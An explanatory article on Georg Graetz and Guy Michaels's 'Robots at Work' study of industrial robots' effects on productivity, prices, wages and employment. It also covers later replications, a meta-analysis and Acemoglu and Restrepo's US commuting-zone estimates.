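# Georg Graetz on robots, automation and productivity

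## Who is Georg Graetz, and how did he and Guy Michaels set out to measure what robots do?

Georg Graetz is a German labor economist who works on technological change, labor markets and the economics of education. His best-known paper is "Robots at Work", which he wrote with Guy Michaels of the London School of Economics (LSE). They circulated it as a discussion paper in March 2015, and the *Review of Economics and Statistics* published the final version in December 2018. It was the first study to use data to estimate how industrial robots had affected productivity and employment across a range of developed countries. Graetz and Michaels (2018) estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual labor productivity growth, and found no significant fall in total employment.

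According to his curriculum vitae (Graetz, 2025), Georg Graetz took his first degree and his doctorate at the LSE, joined Uppsala University as an assistant professor in September 2014, and became an associate professor there in 2020. Since August 2025 he has been a Reader (roughly, an associate professor) at the University of Edinburgh, on leave from Uppsala, where many web pages still place him. His later papers are about which jobs firms automate and what happens to people whose occupations shrink.

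### Forecasts without evidence

In the early 2010s, people talked a lot about robots but knew much less about them. As a rough measure of the talk, Graetz and Michaels (2015) report in their discussion paper *Robots at Work* that the share of items on the *New York Times* website mentioning the word "robots" rose from 0.22 percent in 1990 to 1.76 percent in 2013.

Much of the discussion was about jobs. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated how likely computer-controlled equipment was to take over each of 702 occupations, and concluded that about 47 percent of US employment was at risk. They based their estimates on what engineers could plausibly get machines to do, and acknowledged that many other factors affect a firm's decision to automate. The 47 percent is therefore an estimate of how many jobs could technically be automated, not of how many would be lost. For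 *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014), Pew Research Center asked 1,896 experts whether AI and robots would have displaced more jobs than they created by 2025; 48 percent said yes and 52 percent said no. The experts had chosen to take part, so their answers may not represent any wider profession, but the near-even split suggests there was little evidence to settle the question.

Economists knew much more about computers than about robots. After Robert Solow complained in 1987 that he could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, they spent two decades studying the subject. Mary O'Mahony and Marcel Timmer estimated that information and communication technology added 0.6 percentage points to annual labor productivity growth in the European Union between 1995 and 2005, and 1.0 in the United States. Michaels and two co-authors had studied whether that technology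 shifted demand away from middle-skilled workers. None of this research applied to robots, because most of a robot's hardware does not count as information technology. Macroeconomists were also debating whether productivity growth was slowing permanently, and nobody knew whether robots were helping to raise it.

### What there was to measure

Graetz and Michaels use two measures of productivity. Labor productivity is value added per hour worked, where value added is the value of an industry's output minus the value of what it buys from others. Labor productivity can rise just because each worker has more equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP) is a stricter measure, because its growth is only the part of output growth that growth in labor and capital does not explain. If robots produced just enough to cover their own cost, labor productivity would rise but TFP would not.

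They measure robot use by robot density, the number of robots per million hours worked by people. A million hours is a year's work for roughly 570 full-time employees, at 1,750 hours each. The robot industry's own statistics use the number of workers instead, which doesn't account for differences in how long people work.

Finding that productivity grew faster where robot density grew faster would not be enough to show that robots raised productivity, because the causation may run the other way. A booming industry has the money and the motive to buy robots, and robot makers may aim their products at industries they expect to boom. Measurement error is also a problem. Random errors in the robot counts usually push the estimated effect toward zero, and because hours worked are used to calculate both robot density and labor productivity, an error in the hours changes both at once.

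Economists' usual remedy is an instrumental variable, or instrument, which is a factor that shifts robot use but should affect the outcome only through robot use. The researcher then uses only the part of the change in robot use that the instrument predicts. In a column for the policy site VoxEU, Graetz and Michaels explain that they based theirs on the work people did before robots were common. Their first instrument, replaceable hours, is the share of an industry's 1980 working hours in occupations whose work robots could do, wholly or partly, by 2012. This deals with reverse causation, because a boom in the late 1990s cannot have altered the mix of jobs in 1980. But the method also assumes that industries with many welders and assemblers in 1980 had no other reasons to develop differently after 1993, which may not hold.

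### Counting the robots

The robot data come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), which collects delivery figures from nearly all the world's suppliers. The IFR uses the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition of an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with three or more axes. This excludes mechanical arms that can do only one job or cannot be reprogrammed. Typical industrial robots weld, assemble, cut, dispense or handle materials. The study does not cover service robots, such as those in hospitals.

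Production should depend on how many robots are in the factories, but deliveries count only the new ones, so Graetz and Michaels estimated the total stock. They started with the IFR's estimate for 1993, then each year subtracted ten percent for wear and obsolescence and added new deliveries. An industry with 1,000 robots and 300 deliveries would have 1,200 robots a year later. The IFR instead assumes that every robot works for exactly twelve years. Graetz and Michaels thought this less conventional, but they had to accept it for the 1993 estimate.

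They joined these stocks to EU KLEMS, a database of industry accounts with value added, hours, wages and capital for each industry, country and year. The two sources classify industries differently, so Graetz and Michaels could match only 14 of the 28 industries in EU KLEMS: most of manufacturing, plus agriculture, mining, utilities, construction, and education with research and development. With 17 countries (fourteen in Europe, the United States, South Korea and Australia), that makes 238 country-industry pairs, such as German car making or Italian textiles. The study mainly compares how much these pairs changed between 1993, when the IFR series starts, and 2007. EU KLEMS coverage becomes very patchy after 2007, and stopping there also excludes the Great Recession.

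The data have some large gaps. For ten of the 17 countries, including the United States, the IFR did not break down deliveries by industry in the early years; the American breakdown begins only in 2004. Graetz and Michaels filled in the missing years by assuming that each industry's share of deliveries was the same as in the years they could observe. For those countries, the 1993 starting point is therefore partly projected back from the 2000s. When they reran their main estimates on the other seven countries alone, the results did not change substantially. They left out about 16 percent of deliveries because the IFR could not assign them to a usable industry. The sample also excludes Japan, one of the biggest users of robots, because a reclassification had caused implausible breaks in its series, and China, because it lacked industry accounts for the early years.

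### Cheaper robots, and more of them

Graetz and Michaels argue that the most natural explanation for why robots spread when they did is their falling price. The IFR surveyed list prices in six countries (the United States, France, Germany, Italy, Sweden and the United Kingdom), and on average these fell by about half from 1990 to 2005. Adjusted for improvements in quality, the price in 2005 was about one fifth of its 1990 level. Wages in the same countries meanwhile rose by 58 percent on average, so relative to an hour of labor, a robot of given quality cost about an eighth of what it had in 1990.

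The timing of the fall is less certain than its size. Nobody surveyed the characteristics of robots from 1991 to 1998, and the IFR filled in the quality-adjusted figures for those years. By its figures, a good part of the drop came before the study period, since the quality-adjusted price fell by only around half from 1993 to 2005. The VoxEU column imprecisely places the whole 80 percent fall within the sample period.

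Average robot density across the 17 countries rose from 0.58 robots per million hours worked in 1993 to 1.48 in 2007, or from about one robot per thousand full-time workers to between two and three. Countries differed widely. Germany started at 1.71 and added 2.73, while the United States started at 0.41 and added 0.97. Greece had practically no robots at either date. Industries differed even more, with rapid growth in a few and little change in most others. Makers of transport equipment, chiefly cars, started at 5.4 and added 8.1, while construction started at 0.01 and added 0.02. In the median country-industry pair, density rose by only 0.02.

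### Why cheaper robots can add jobs or remove them

Before presenting their estimates in the 2015 paper, Graetz and Michaels use a deliberately simple model to work out what economic theory predicts. The model has two sectors, one that produces with robots and workers and one that produces with workers alone. Firms can rent as many robots as they like at the going rate, the total number of workers is fixed, and workers move freely between the sectors.

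Two quantities determine the outcome. The first, σ (sigma), measures how readily firms switch between robots and workers. If σ is 2, a one percent fall in the rent of a robot relative to the wage raises the number of robots per worker by about two percent. The second, ε (epsilon), measures in the same way how readily consumers switch between the two sectors' goods when their relative price changes.

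Suppose robots get cheaper. Firms use more of them per worker, so output per worker rises in the robot-using sector. Its goods become cheaper relative to the other sector's, and people buy more of them. All of that holds whatever the values of σ and ε. Employment is another matter, because each unit of output now takes fewer hours of work while the sector sells more units. Graetz and Michaels derive the balance between the two:

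L_R / L_N = (Y_R / L_R)^(ε/σ − 1)

The left side is the number of workers in the robot-using sector divided by the number in the other sector. Y_R / L_R is output per worker in the robot-using sector. Robots raise output per worker, so the direction in which workers move depends on the sign of the exponent. The robot-using sector gains workers if ε is larger than σ, loses them if ε is smaller, and keeps the same number if the two are equal.

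For example, suppose there are 900 workers and σ is 2. At first robots are so expensive that firms use practically none. Each worker makes one unit of output in either sector, and the workers split evenly, 450 and 450. Then the rent falls until firms use one robot per worker. Under the model's production function, this raises output per worker in the robot-using sector from 1 to 4. Half of that output pays for the robot and half goes to wages, so a worker can now buy twice as many robot-made goods, and the price of those goods has halved relative to the other sector's.

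If ε is 3, halving the relative price multiplies relative sales by eight (two to the third power). Each unit needs only a quarter of the labor it used to, so relative employment doubles, with 600 people now working in the robot-using sector and 300 in the other. If ε is 1, relative sales only double, which does not make up for the saving in labor, so 300 people work in the robot-using sector and 600 in the other. The two cases have the same robots and the same gain in output per worker, and differ only in how strongly customers respond to the lower price.

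Which case is realistic depends on the comparison. Car making and construction in one country sell very different things, so cheaper cars will not draw many buyers away from housing, and ε should be small. German and American car makers sell close substitutes, so between them ε may be large. Graetz and Michaels think that both comparisons are relevant to their data. The second implies that jobs gained by an industry in one country may partly be jobs lost by its rivals abroad.

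This model can neither produce mass unemployment nor rule it out, because it fixes the number of workers and gives every one of them a job. It can only predict where they work. It also treats all workers as alike. Graetz and Michaels note that if robots replace low-skilled workers more easily than others, low-skilled workers would be more likely to lose hours in the sectors that use robots.

The bare model also assumes that one sector uses robots and the other does not. The journal article models the decision to adopt them. Graetz and Michaels (2015) present the first version of this richer model in conference slides from October of that year, also titled *Robots at Work*. The model has many industries, and in each, robots can do only a certain share of the tasks. A firm can produce with workers alone, or it can pay a fixed cost to set up production with robots and then hand over the tasks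 that robots can do.

Whether adopting robots pays depends on the share of tasks they can do. Suppose a robot does a task for half of what a worker costs. A firm then saves about five percent of its labor bill if robots can do a tenth of the work, which may not cover the setup cost, but about twenty percent if they can do four tenths. Industries with many replaceable tasks therefore adopt robots first. As robot prices fall, more industries find the fixed cost worth paying, and those with the largest replaceable share respond most strongly. In industries that adopt robots, output per hour rises and goods get cheaper. Wages rise too, because labor has become more productive and its supply is fixed.

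This is also the theoretical reason for using the instrument. If the model is right, an industry's mix of jobs in 1980 should predict how many robots it bought once they became cheap.

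## What did "Robots at Work" find about productivity, prices and jobs?

To compare the country-industry pairs, Graetz and Michaels used this regression:

ΔY_ci = β₁ + β₂ · rank(Δrobots_ci) + β₃ · controls_ci + ε_ci

ΔY_ci is the 1993–2007 change in an outcome, such as the logarithm of labor productivity, in industry i of country c. The rank, or percentile measure, is a country-industry pair's position from 0 to 1 when all pairs are ordered by the change in their robot density. β₂ is therefore the difference in ΔY_ci between the top- and bottom-ranked pairs, and ε_ci is the part of ΔY_ci that the regression doesn't explain. The regression weights all countries equally and weights industries within each country by their hours worked in 1993.

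The controls include country effects, a separate constant for each country, so the regression compares industries only with others in the same country. Otherwise, the estimate would be affected by differences in countries' growth that had nothing to do with robots. Hungary's labor productivity grew twice as fast as Germany's, though Hungary added hardly any robots and Germany added the most. In the 2015 paper, Graetz and Michaels estimated β₂ for labor productivity at 0.36 without country effects and 0.57 with them. The journal article adds controls for wages and capital per unit of labor in 1993, the later change in capital per unit of labor, and the change in information technology's share of capital. Without these, if industries that bought robots also bought a lot of other new equipment, the regression would overstate the robots' effect on productivity.

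### Why ranks?

Robot density hardly rose in half of the country-industry pairs, while in one it rose by 28 robots per million hours. A straight line fitted to these changes depends heavily on the few pairs with the largest increases. Graetz and Michaels plotted productivity growth against both the raw changes in robot density and the ranks of those changes. A straight line fitted the ranks much better, although their model gives, if anything, more reason to use the raw changes.

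The drawback of using ranks is that equal steps in rank correspond to very different changes in robot density. From the lowest quarter of pairs to the highest, the average changes in density were −0.02, 0.01, 0.13 and 3.48. The productivity finding does not depend entirely on ranks, since with raw changes each extra robot per million hours was still associated with about 3 percent higher labor productivity. But in *Robots at Work? Pitfalls of Industry Level Data* (2021), Karim Bekhtiar, Benjamin Bittschi and Richard Sellner re-ran the published analysis with the original code and found that neither instrument predicts the raw changes strongly enough to pass the usual test of instrument strength.

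### Two instruments from the jobs of 1980

To build the replaceable-hours instrument, Graetz and Michaels started from the IFR's list of robot applications, such as welding, processing and assembling. They classed an occupation in the 2000 US census as replaceable if its title contained one of these words. They then applied these labels to workers in the 1980 census and calculated the share of each industry's hours worked in replaceable occupations. The method is crude because it counts an occupation either fully or not at all, however much of the work a robot could do. But the measure does predict robot use: with the article's controls, an industry whose share of replaceable hours was ten percentage points higher ranked about 12 percentiles higher in robot growth.

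Using 1980 jobs guards against reverse causation, but the list of applications dates from 2012, and engineers may have developed robots for the industries most likely to pay for them. The article's other instrument, reaching and handling, does not use the list. It measures how much an industry's 1980 jobs required these tasks compared with other physical tasks, and so relies on the physical tasks that robot arms do well.

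Graetz and Michaels acknowledge that neither instrument is perfect. Both use American data and give each industry the same value in all 17 countries, so they cannot be used to separate the effect of robots from that of anything else that happened to the same industries everywhere, such as new software or competition from China.

Graetz and Michaels checked whether productivity was already growing faster in industries with many replaceable hours before those industries had robots. They found no sign of this between 1979 and 1993 among 72 country-industry pairs that had no robots in 1993. The coefficient of productivity growth on replaceable hours was −0.13, compared with 1.15 for the full sample in the robot years. The standard error of the earlier estimate, a measure of how far chance alone might move it, was 0.56, so the check rules out an earlier trend as strong as the later one but not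 a moderate one.

### The estimates

The table shows the article's full-sample estimates, as reproduced by Bekhtiar and colleagues, with standard errors in brackets. Each estimate is the difference between the top and bottom of the ranking by robot growth. The first four rows are in log points (for small values, 0.01 is about 1%), and the last three are in percentage points.

| Change, 1993–2007 | Ordinary regression | Instrument: replaceable hours | Instrument: reaching and handling |
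|---|---|---|---|
| Labor productivity | 0.663 (0.236) | 1.051 (0.380) | 1.020 (0.421) |
| TFP | 0.465 (0.188) | 0.786 (0.317) | 0.641 (0.364) |
| Output prices | −0.510 (0.205) | −0.716 (0.351) | −0.709 (0.383) |
| Hourly wages | 0.038 (0.017) | 0.087 (0.021) | 0.118 (0.031) |
| High-skilled share of hours | 1.6 (1.8) | 1.2 (2.8) | 6.0 (3.1) |
| Middle-skilled share of hours | 4.1 (2.9) | 7.4 (4.4) | 2.9 (4.2) |
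| Low-skilled share of hours | −5.7 (1.6) | −8.6 (2.7) | −8.9 (3.6) |

For example, an industry at the 75th percentile of robot growth is 25 percentile points above one at the median in the same country. A quarter of 0.663 is about 0.17 log points, so over the fourteen years, labor productivity in the first industry would have risen about 18 percent relative to the second, or about 1.2 percentage points more a year.

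The instruments give estimates more than 50% larger than those from the ordinary regression. If booming industries simply bought more robots, the instruments should give smaller estimates. Graetz and Michaels found it plausible that random errors in the robot data could explain the increase, but to explain all of it, errors would have to make up more than a third of the variation in the ranks. The instruments may also reflect other advantages of the same industries, or the gap may be partly chance, since the standard errors are large.

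### How 0.66 becomes 0.36 points a year

To calculate how much robots contributed to growth, which the coefficient in the table does not show, Graetz and Michaels estimated how much each pair would have grown if it had kept its 1993 robot density until 2007. They moved each pair to the rank that corresponds to no change in density, multiplied the difference in rank by a coefficient, and subtracted the result from the pair's actual growth. The 2015 paper uses a coefficient of 0.352, from an ordinary regression with industry effects as well as country effects. They considered this conservative because their estimates using instruments were higher.

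On this calculation, labor productivity in the 14 industries would have been about 16 percent lower in 2007. These industries produced a third or less of each country's value added, and Graetz and Michaels assumed that the rest of the economy used no robots. In their October 2015 slides, they put the loss for the whole economy at 5.1 percent, or 0.36 percentage points a year over fourteen years. The article compares this with average labor productivity growth of 2.4 percent a year, so robots would account for about 15 percent of that growth. The 2015 paper gives an average of 2 percent, which would make the share 18 percent.

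The 2015 paper also gives 0.37 points for growth in gross domestic product (GDP), which people sometimes confuse with the figure for labor productivity. Even the abstract of the accepted manuscript in the LSE's repository gives 0.37 for labor productivity, where the published abstract gives 0.36.

The difference between 0.36 and 0.37 is trivial compared with the uncertainty in the coefficient. When Bekhtiar and colleagues added industry effects to the article's specification, they got 0.274 with a standard error of 0.182, not statistically distinguishable from zero. Scaling the calculation down in proportion would give roughly 0.28 points a year. Industry effects are a demanding test because robot use differs mostly between industries, but they are also the best protection against attributing an industry's other advantages to its robots.

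### Is a gain that large plausible?

Graetz and Michaels compare their figure with Nicholas Crafts's estimate that steam added about 0.35 percentage points a year to British labor productivity growth between 1850 and 1910. The annual rates are almost the same, but steam's contribution lasted about four times as long. Robots contributed less than O'Mahony and Timmer estimate that information technology did, but there was also far less robot capital. The annual services of information technology were worth at least five times as much as those of robots.

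Robots were a very small investment compared with the estimated gain. They made up 0.64 percent of all capital services in the 17 countries. If capital earns about a third of national income, robots cost around 0.2 percent of income a year. The IFR says software, peripherals and engineering might triple the value of the robots, which would raise the cost to 0.6 percent. The estimated gain of about 5 percent is at least eight times that.

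The journal article offers some evidence that returns can be this high. It cites 24 case studies from Universal Robots, a Danish maker of robot arms, in which buyers recovered what they spent in two to 18 months. Graetz and Michaels value a year of a robot's services at 15 percent of its price, to cover wear and interest. A robot that pays for itself in 18 months earns over four times that amount a year, and one that does so in two months earns 40 times as much. The cases are therefore consistent with the estimate, but a manufacturer has an incentive to publicize its most satisfied customers, and Universal Robots sold its first robot only in 2008, after the study period.

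The returns also seem to diminish. When Graetz and Michaels divided the pairs into quarters by robot growth, labor productivity grew by 0.12 log points more in the second quarter than in the lowest, 0.20 more in the third and 0.45 more in the highest. From the second quarter to the third, productivity growth rises by 0.08 log points with only 0.12 more robots per million hours. From the third to the highest, it rises by 0.25 with 3.35 more robots, so the gain per additional robot is about a ninth as large. Graetz and Michaels conclude that robots become less useful as an industry adds more of them, so adding ever more is "not a panacea for growth".

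Another explanation is that the lower quarters differ for reasons that have little to do with robots. The difference between the second quarter and the third is about one robot for every 4,800 full-time workers, which seems too small to raise productivity by 8 percent.

### Who gained

Total factor productivity rose along with labor productivity, so the gain did not come only from giving workers more equipment. Prices fell, as the model predicts, by about three quarters as much as productivity rose, which suggests that customers received much of the benefit.

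Wages rose much less than productivity. The ordinary estimate implies that hourly pay differed by about 1 percent between the median and the 75th percentile of robot growth, compared with 18 percent for productivity. But the regression is poorly suited to detecting a general rise in wages. If workers move freely between industries, as the model assumes, a gain in one industry raises pay in all of them, and the country effects absorb that rise. Graetz and Michaels found no significant change in labor's share of income, though their estimates were negative and imprecise.

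### Did robots reduce employment?

According to the published abstract, robots "did not significantly reduce total employment". In statistics, "not significantly" means only that the data are compatible with no effect, though they may also be compatible with a large one. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly two standard errors on either side of the estimate, gives the range of effects compatible with the data.

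In the 2015 paper, the ordinary regression with country effects gave an estimate of 0.03 for total hours, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.22. Moving from the median to the 75th percentile of robot growth, that means anything from 4 percent fewer hours to 6 percent more. With replaceable hours as the instrument, the estimate was −0.27 and the interval ran from −0.57 to 0.04, which means anything from 13 percent fewer hours to 1 percent more. The data therefore do not exclude a serious loss of 13 percent of an industry's working hours over fourteen years.

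The statistical significance of the second estimate depends on how one calculates its standard error. When Graetz and Michaels allowed for shocks shared by all the industries in a country, the standard error fell from 0.155 to 0.123, and the confidence interval, from −0.51 to −0.02, no longer included zero. The October slides report a similar estimate of −0.28, with a standard error of 0.13, but still describe the effect on hours as not significant.

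These calculations probably make the estimate look too precise, because the instrument has only 14 different values and the same shock may hit an industry in every country. Bekhtiar and colleagues allow for both problems. Their standard error for labor productivity with this instrument is 0.380, compared with 0.126 for the 2015 paper's estimate that allows only for shocks within countries. With a similar increase in the standard error for hours, the interval would again extend well past zero, but it would also include even larger job losses.

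The estimate also depends on which industries are in the sample. Agriculture and construction both had almost no robots, but hours fell sharply in agriculture and rose sharply in construction. When Graetz and Michaels left out agriculture, robots appeared to reduce hours significantly. When they kept only industries whose products are traded, robots appeared to increase hours, with estimates of 0.50 in the ordinary regression and 0.62 with the instrument. Adding industry effects lowered the ordinary estimate to 0.05. The full-sample estimate is therefore near zero partly because industries that grew and industries that shrank for other reasons offset each other.

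"Total employment" in the study means the hours of all workers in the 14 industries, which do not include shops, hotels, hospitals or offices. If a car maker replaces a welder with a robot and the welder then finds work in a hotel, the study counts the lost hours but not the new ones. Comparing industries within a country also cannot detect a change that affects them all equally.

### Who lost hours

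The evidence of harm is clearer for low-skilled workers, broadly those who did not finish high school. All three estimates in the table show a significant fall in their share of hours worked. Moving from the median to the 75th percentile of robot growth corresponds to a fall of 1.4 percentage points in the ordinary estimate and about 2.2 with either instrument.

In 2015, Graetz and Michaels also thought that middle-skilled workers, a group that includes high school graduates and people with some college or vocational training, had lost out. Using the instrument, they estimated changes in hours of −0.43 for low-skilled workers, −0.26 for middle-skilled workers and close to zero for high-skilled workers. The first two estimates were statistically significant. In a summary for general readers in an LSE magazine, they wrote that fears of large-scale job destruction had not materialized, but that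 there was some evidence of losses for low- and middle-skilled workers. *Estimating the impact of robots on productivity and employment* also described robots as a possible threat to both groups.

By October 2015, the estimate for middle-skilled workers in the slides had shrunk to −0.04, with a standard error of 0.10, and was no longer significant. The estimate for low-skilled workers was −0.21 and still significant. The published abstract mentions only low-skilled workers. The article measures each group's share of hours, while the 2015 paper emphasizes hours themselves, and a group that loses hours can still gain share if another group loses more. The article's estimates for the middle-skilled share are positive, though none is significant at the 5 percent level.

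## Do the findings hold up?

Nearly all industrial robots are in factories, but five of the 14 industries in "Robots at Work" are outside manufacturing. Bekhtiar and colleagues reran the original code without those five, and most of the results disappeared, as they reported in a working paper in February 2021. They softened this conclusion in a revision that December, and a journal published the softer version in 2024.

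### Factories compared with farms

From 1993 to 2007, robot density rose by an average of 1.97 robots per million hours in the nine manufacturing industries. It rose by 0.08 in the other five (agriculture, mining, construction, utilities, and education with research). A regression on all 14 industries therefore mostly compares factories with farms, building sites and schools, which differ in many ways besides their use of robots. Manufacturers compete on price with producers abroad, whereas governments regulate utilities and subsidize farming, and schools serve a national market. If productivity rose faster in factories for reasons like these, the difference would appear in the regression as an effect of robots.

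Ranking country-industry pairs by how many robots they added hides how much the gaps between them differ. Bekhtiar and colleagues calculate that the pair at the median added only 0.087 more robots per million hours than the pair at the 5th percentile. The gap between the median and the 95th percentile was 7.823, about 90 times as large. Both gaps span 45 percentiles, so the percentile measure treats them as equal.

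Ranks can make industries look similar even when they added robots at very different rates. In the December version, Bekhtiar and colleagues give education and research an average rank of 0.44 and textiles 0.46, though textiles added five times as many robots per million hours.

The main problem is the choice of industries in the sample, rather than the use of ranks. With raw changes in robot density, the ordinary estimate for labor productivity also fell to about zero once the non-manufacturing industries were removed.

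### What is left within manufacturing

In the ordinary regression, the estimate for labor productivity fell from 0.663 for all industries to 0.024 for manufacturing alone. The standard error was 0.191, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.35 to 0.40 and excludes the original estimate. This is good evidence that the original estimate came largely from differences between manufacturing and other industries.

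The result with replaceable hours as the instrument is less decisive. The estimate fell from 1.051 to 0.210, but its interval runs from −0.68 to 1.10, which includes zero and, just barely, the original estimate. Only 144 country-industry pairs remain, too few to distinguish no effect from an effect of the original size.

Adding industry effects gives a third comparison, of the same industry across countries. Here, including farms and schools in the sample hardly changes the estimate, which is 0.274 with them and 0.237 without. Neither estimate is statistically significant.

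Bekhtiar and colleagues then added controls for the age of the workforce in 1993 and for information technology's initial share of capital. They controlled for age because the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo had argued that robots mostly replace middle-aged workers. As a population ages, these workers become scarce and expensive, so firms have more reason to automate. Aging may also affect productivity directly, and if it does, leaving it out would distort the estimates. The table shows the results with replaceable hours as the instrument. Standard errors are in brackets.

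| Change, 1993–2007 | All industries | Manufacturing | Manufacturing, with the added controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor productivity | 1.051 (0.380) | 0.210 (0.454) | 0.616 (0.295) |
| TFP | 0.786 (0.317) | 0.388 (0.345) | 0.668 (0.250) |
| Output prices | −0.716 (0.351) | −0.064 (0.432) | −0.411 (0.344) |
| Hourly wages | 0.087 (0.021) | −0.008 (0.016) | −0.022 (0.013) |
| Low-skilled share of hours (percentage points) | −8.6 (2.7) | 0.8 (1.1) | 0.3 (1.2) |

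The productivity gains reappear, and for labor productivity they are a little over half their original size. Limiting the sample to the 12 countries with age data does not explain why they reappear, since the estimate for those countries without the added controls is 0.197.

The recovery is still rather fragile. Adding a few controls should not triple the estimate if the instrument were unrelated to everything else that affects productivity, as Bekhtiar and colleagues themselves conclude. The age groups they use as controls are a crude measure of how many workers have skills that robots can replace, so a better measure might change the estimate again.

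The results for workers do not reappear. The wage gain becomes a small loss, significant only at the 10 percent level, and the fall in the low-skilled share of hours disappears. With the added controls, the ordinary regression instead shows the middle-skilled share falling by 1.3 percentage points between the bottom and the top of the ranking. That would fit job polarization, in which employment shifts from the middle of the skill range toward both ends, but the estimate with the instrument is smaller and not significant. One result that does favor Graetz and Michaels is that the low-skilled share still fell significantly within manufacturing, by 2.0 percentage points, with industry effects and their original controls.

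The reaching-and-handling instrument fares worst. An instrument has to push robot use in the same direction across the whole sample, a condition called monotonicity. Industries with more reaching and handling in 1980 later adopted more robots when all 14 industries are compared, but fewer when only manufacturing industries are. This makes no sense if the instrument measures work that robot arms do well. It seems to predict robot use in the full sample only because manufacturing had both more reaching and handling and more robots than other sectors. Bekhtiar and colleagues advise researchers to stop using it, and its estimate of 1.020 for labor productivity should not count as confirmation of the 1.051 from replaceable hours. The replaceable-hours instrument passes the monotonicity test, and its relationship with robot use is steeper within manufacturing than across all industries.

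### From "collapse" to half

In February, Bekhtiar and colleagues wrote in their abstract that the effects "collapse" in the industries that use many robots. In December, they wrote that the effect on labor productivity halves. Much of the difference comes from adding mining to the nine manufacturing industries and including the initial share of information technology from the start. Even before they controlled for age, the estimate with replaceable hours rose from 0.210 to 0.516, though it was still not significant. When they also controlled for age and import competition, it was 0.614, compared with 1.207 for all industries.

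Mining added about as few robots as textiles, so it is an odd industry to include in a sample of heavy robot users. Bekhtiar and colleagues argue that mining, like manufacturing, faces world prices, and report that leaving it out does not change their conclusions.

The December version also has estimates for total hours worked. With all the controls, robots appear to reduce hours across all industries (−0.682, significant) but to raise them within manufacturing and mining (0.617, not quite significant). The sign reverses because hours in manufacturing and mining fell by around 16 percent over the period, while hours in the other industries rose by around 2 percent, so any comparison between the two groups makes robots appear to destroy jobs. Within manufacturing and mining, the positive estimate means that hours fell less where robots spread faster. When Bekhtiar and colleagues held the growth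 of output and prices constant, this estimate dropped to 0.055. Industries with more robots apparently kept workers because they sold more, as happens in Graetz and Michaels's model when customers switch readily to the cheaper producer.

Wages moved the other way, with a clearly significant estimate of −0.054 for manufacturing and mining. Pay at the 75th percentile of robot growth would therefore have been about 1.3 percent lower than at the median.

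Graetz and Michaels had calculated that productivity across the whole economy would have been 5.1 percent lower in 2007 without the increase in robots. In February, Bekhtiar and colleagues put the loss at around 2 percent, and in December they put it at 3.5 percent. The December figure comes to 0.25 percentage points of growth a year, compared with 0.36 in the original calculation. The coefficients behind the three calculations are nearly identical, at 0.352, 0.358 and 0.374, so the disagreement is mostly about which industries to credit with gains and how to convert ranks into a national total. The criticism applies less to the original calculation than to the estimates of 0.66 and 1.05, because Graetz and Michaels based that calculation on a regression with industry effects.

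Bekhtiar and colleagues published the article in the *Journal of Applied Econometrics* in 2024, and it follows the December version. Florian Schneider, an economist who has reviewed this literature, says its main results are that the effect on labor productivity is half as large and the price effects are no longer significant.

### Productivity since 2007

The two versions also differ on whether robots kept raising productivity. For 2008–2015, Bekhtiar and colleagues found no significant effect on productivity or prices in either sample. With replaceable hours as the instrument, the estimates for labor productivity were 0.189 for all industries and 0.085 for manufacturing. The researchers suggested that the main effects of robots might already have been over by 2008. But these estimates cover seven years and the earlier ones cover fourteen, so the later ones need to be doubled before the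 two are compared. The later period also includes the financial crisis.

In December Bekhtiar and colleagues started in 2010 instead and scaled the results up to fourteen years. The estimate for manufacturing and mining was now 0.749, slightly above the one for 1993–2007, with an interval from about −0.35 to 1.85. They called the results for this period "inconclusive". *Replication Package for "Robots at Work?"* (Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner, 2024), the code for the published article, also uses 2010–2015. The new estimate replaces the one in their first working paper, which might otherwise be cited as evidence that robots stopped mattering after 2007.

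Other research points to smaller gains. In *Do robots boost productivity?*, Schneider (2025) reports that Almeida and Sequeira extended the original analysis to more countries and to 2017, and found much weaker effects from 2008 on. Schneider's own meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier research, covers 1,849 estimates from 85 studies. Of the estimates, 57 percent were positive and 3 percent negative at a statistically significant level.

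That favorable count may partly reflect a preference among journals and authors for positive results. Schneider tested for this by looking for gaps in the distribution of published estimates. Compared with a significant positive estimate, an insignificant positive one was almost six times less likely to appear, and a significant negative one almost 20 times less likely. Correcting for this selection left an average effect close to zero. Schneider concludes that robots have so far given productivity a small boost at best. He works for VDMA, the association of German machinery makers, whose interests would favor the opposite conclusion.

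A small average in this meta-analysis does not necessarily mean that a robot adds little, though. The 85 studies measure robots and productivity in different units, so Schneider converts each estimate to a partial correlation:

PCC = t / √(t² + df)

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error, and df, the degrees of freedom, is roughly the number of observations minus the number of coefficients. The main ordinary estimate in "Robots at Work" has a t of 2.8 and about 200 degrees of freedom, which gives a partial correlation of 0.19, moderate by the usual guidelines. The same t in a study of 100,000 firms gives 0.009. Most firms have no robots, so robots can explain very little of the variation in productivity among firms, however useful they are to the few firms that have them. Schneider's weighted average gives more weight to precise estimates, which tend to come from such large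 samples. It is 0.010, while the simple average is 0.093. The evidence of selective publication is a better reason to doubt large effects than the small size of the weighted average.

### Jobs in America and Germany

*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2017) is the best-known challenge on employment. It compared US commuting zones, areas within which most people live and work, from 1990 to 2007. Nobody had counted the robots in each zone, so Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated its exposure to robots from its industries. They multiplied the national increase in robots per worker in each industry by that industry's initial share of local employment, then added up the results. If a tenth of a zone's workers made cars, and car makers nationally added 20 robots per thousand workers, the car industry would add two robots per thousand workers to the zone's exposure.

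American industries may have bought robots for reasons that also affected jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used the spread of robots through the same industries in other advanced economies as an instrument. They estimated that, relative to a zone with no exposure, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.37 percentage points, or about six jobs per robot, and lowered wages by 0.73 percent.

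The national effect may be smaller, because cheaper goods from one zone benefit customers in all the others. Allowing for trade between zones, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that employment fell by 0.34 percentage points and wages by about 0.5 percent. Counting only job losses in the industries most exposed to robots, they estimated declines of 0.18 points and 0.25 percent, or about three jobs per robot. The version published in 2020 gives 0.2 points and 0.42 percent.

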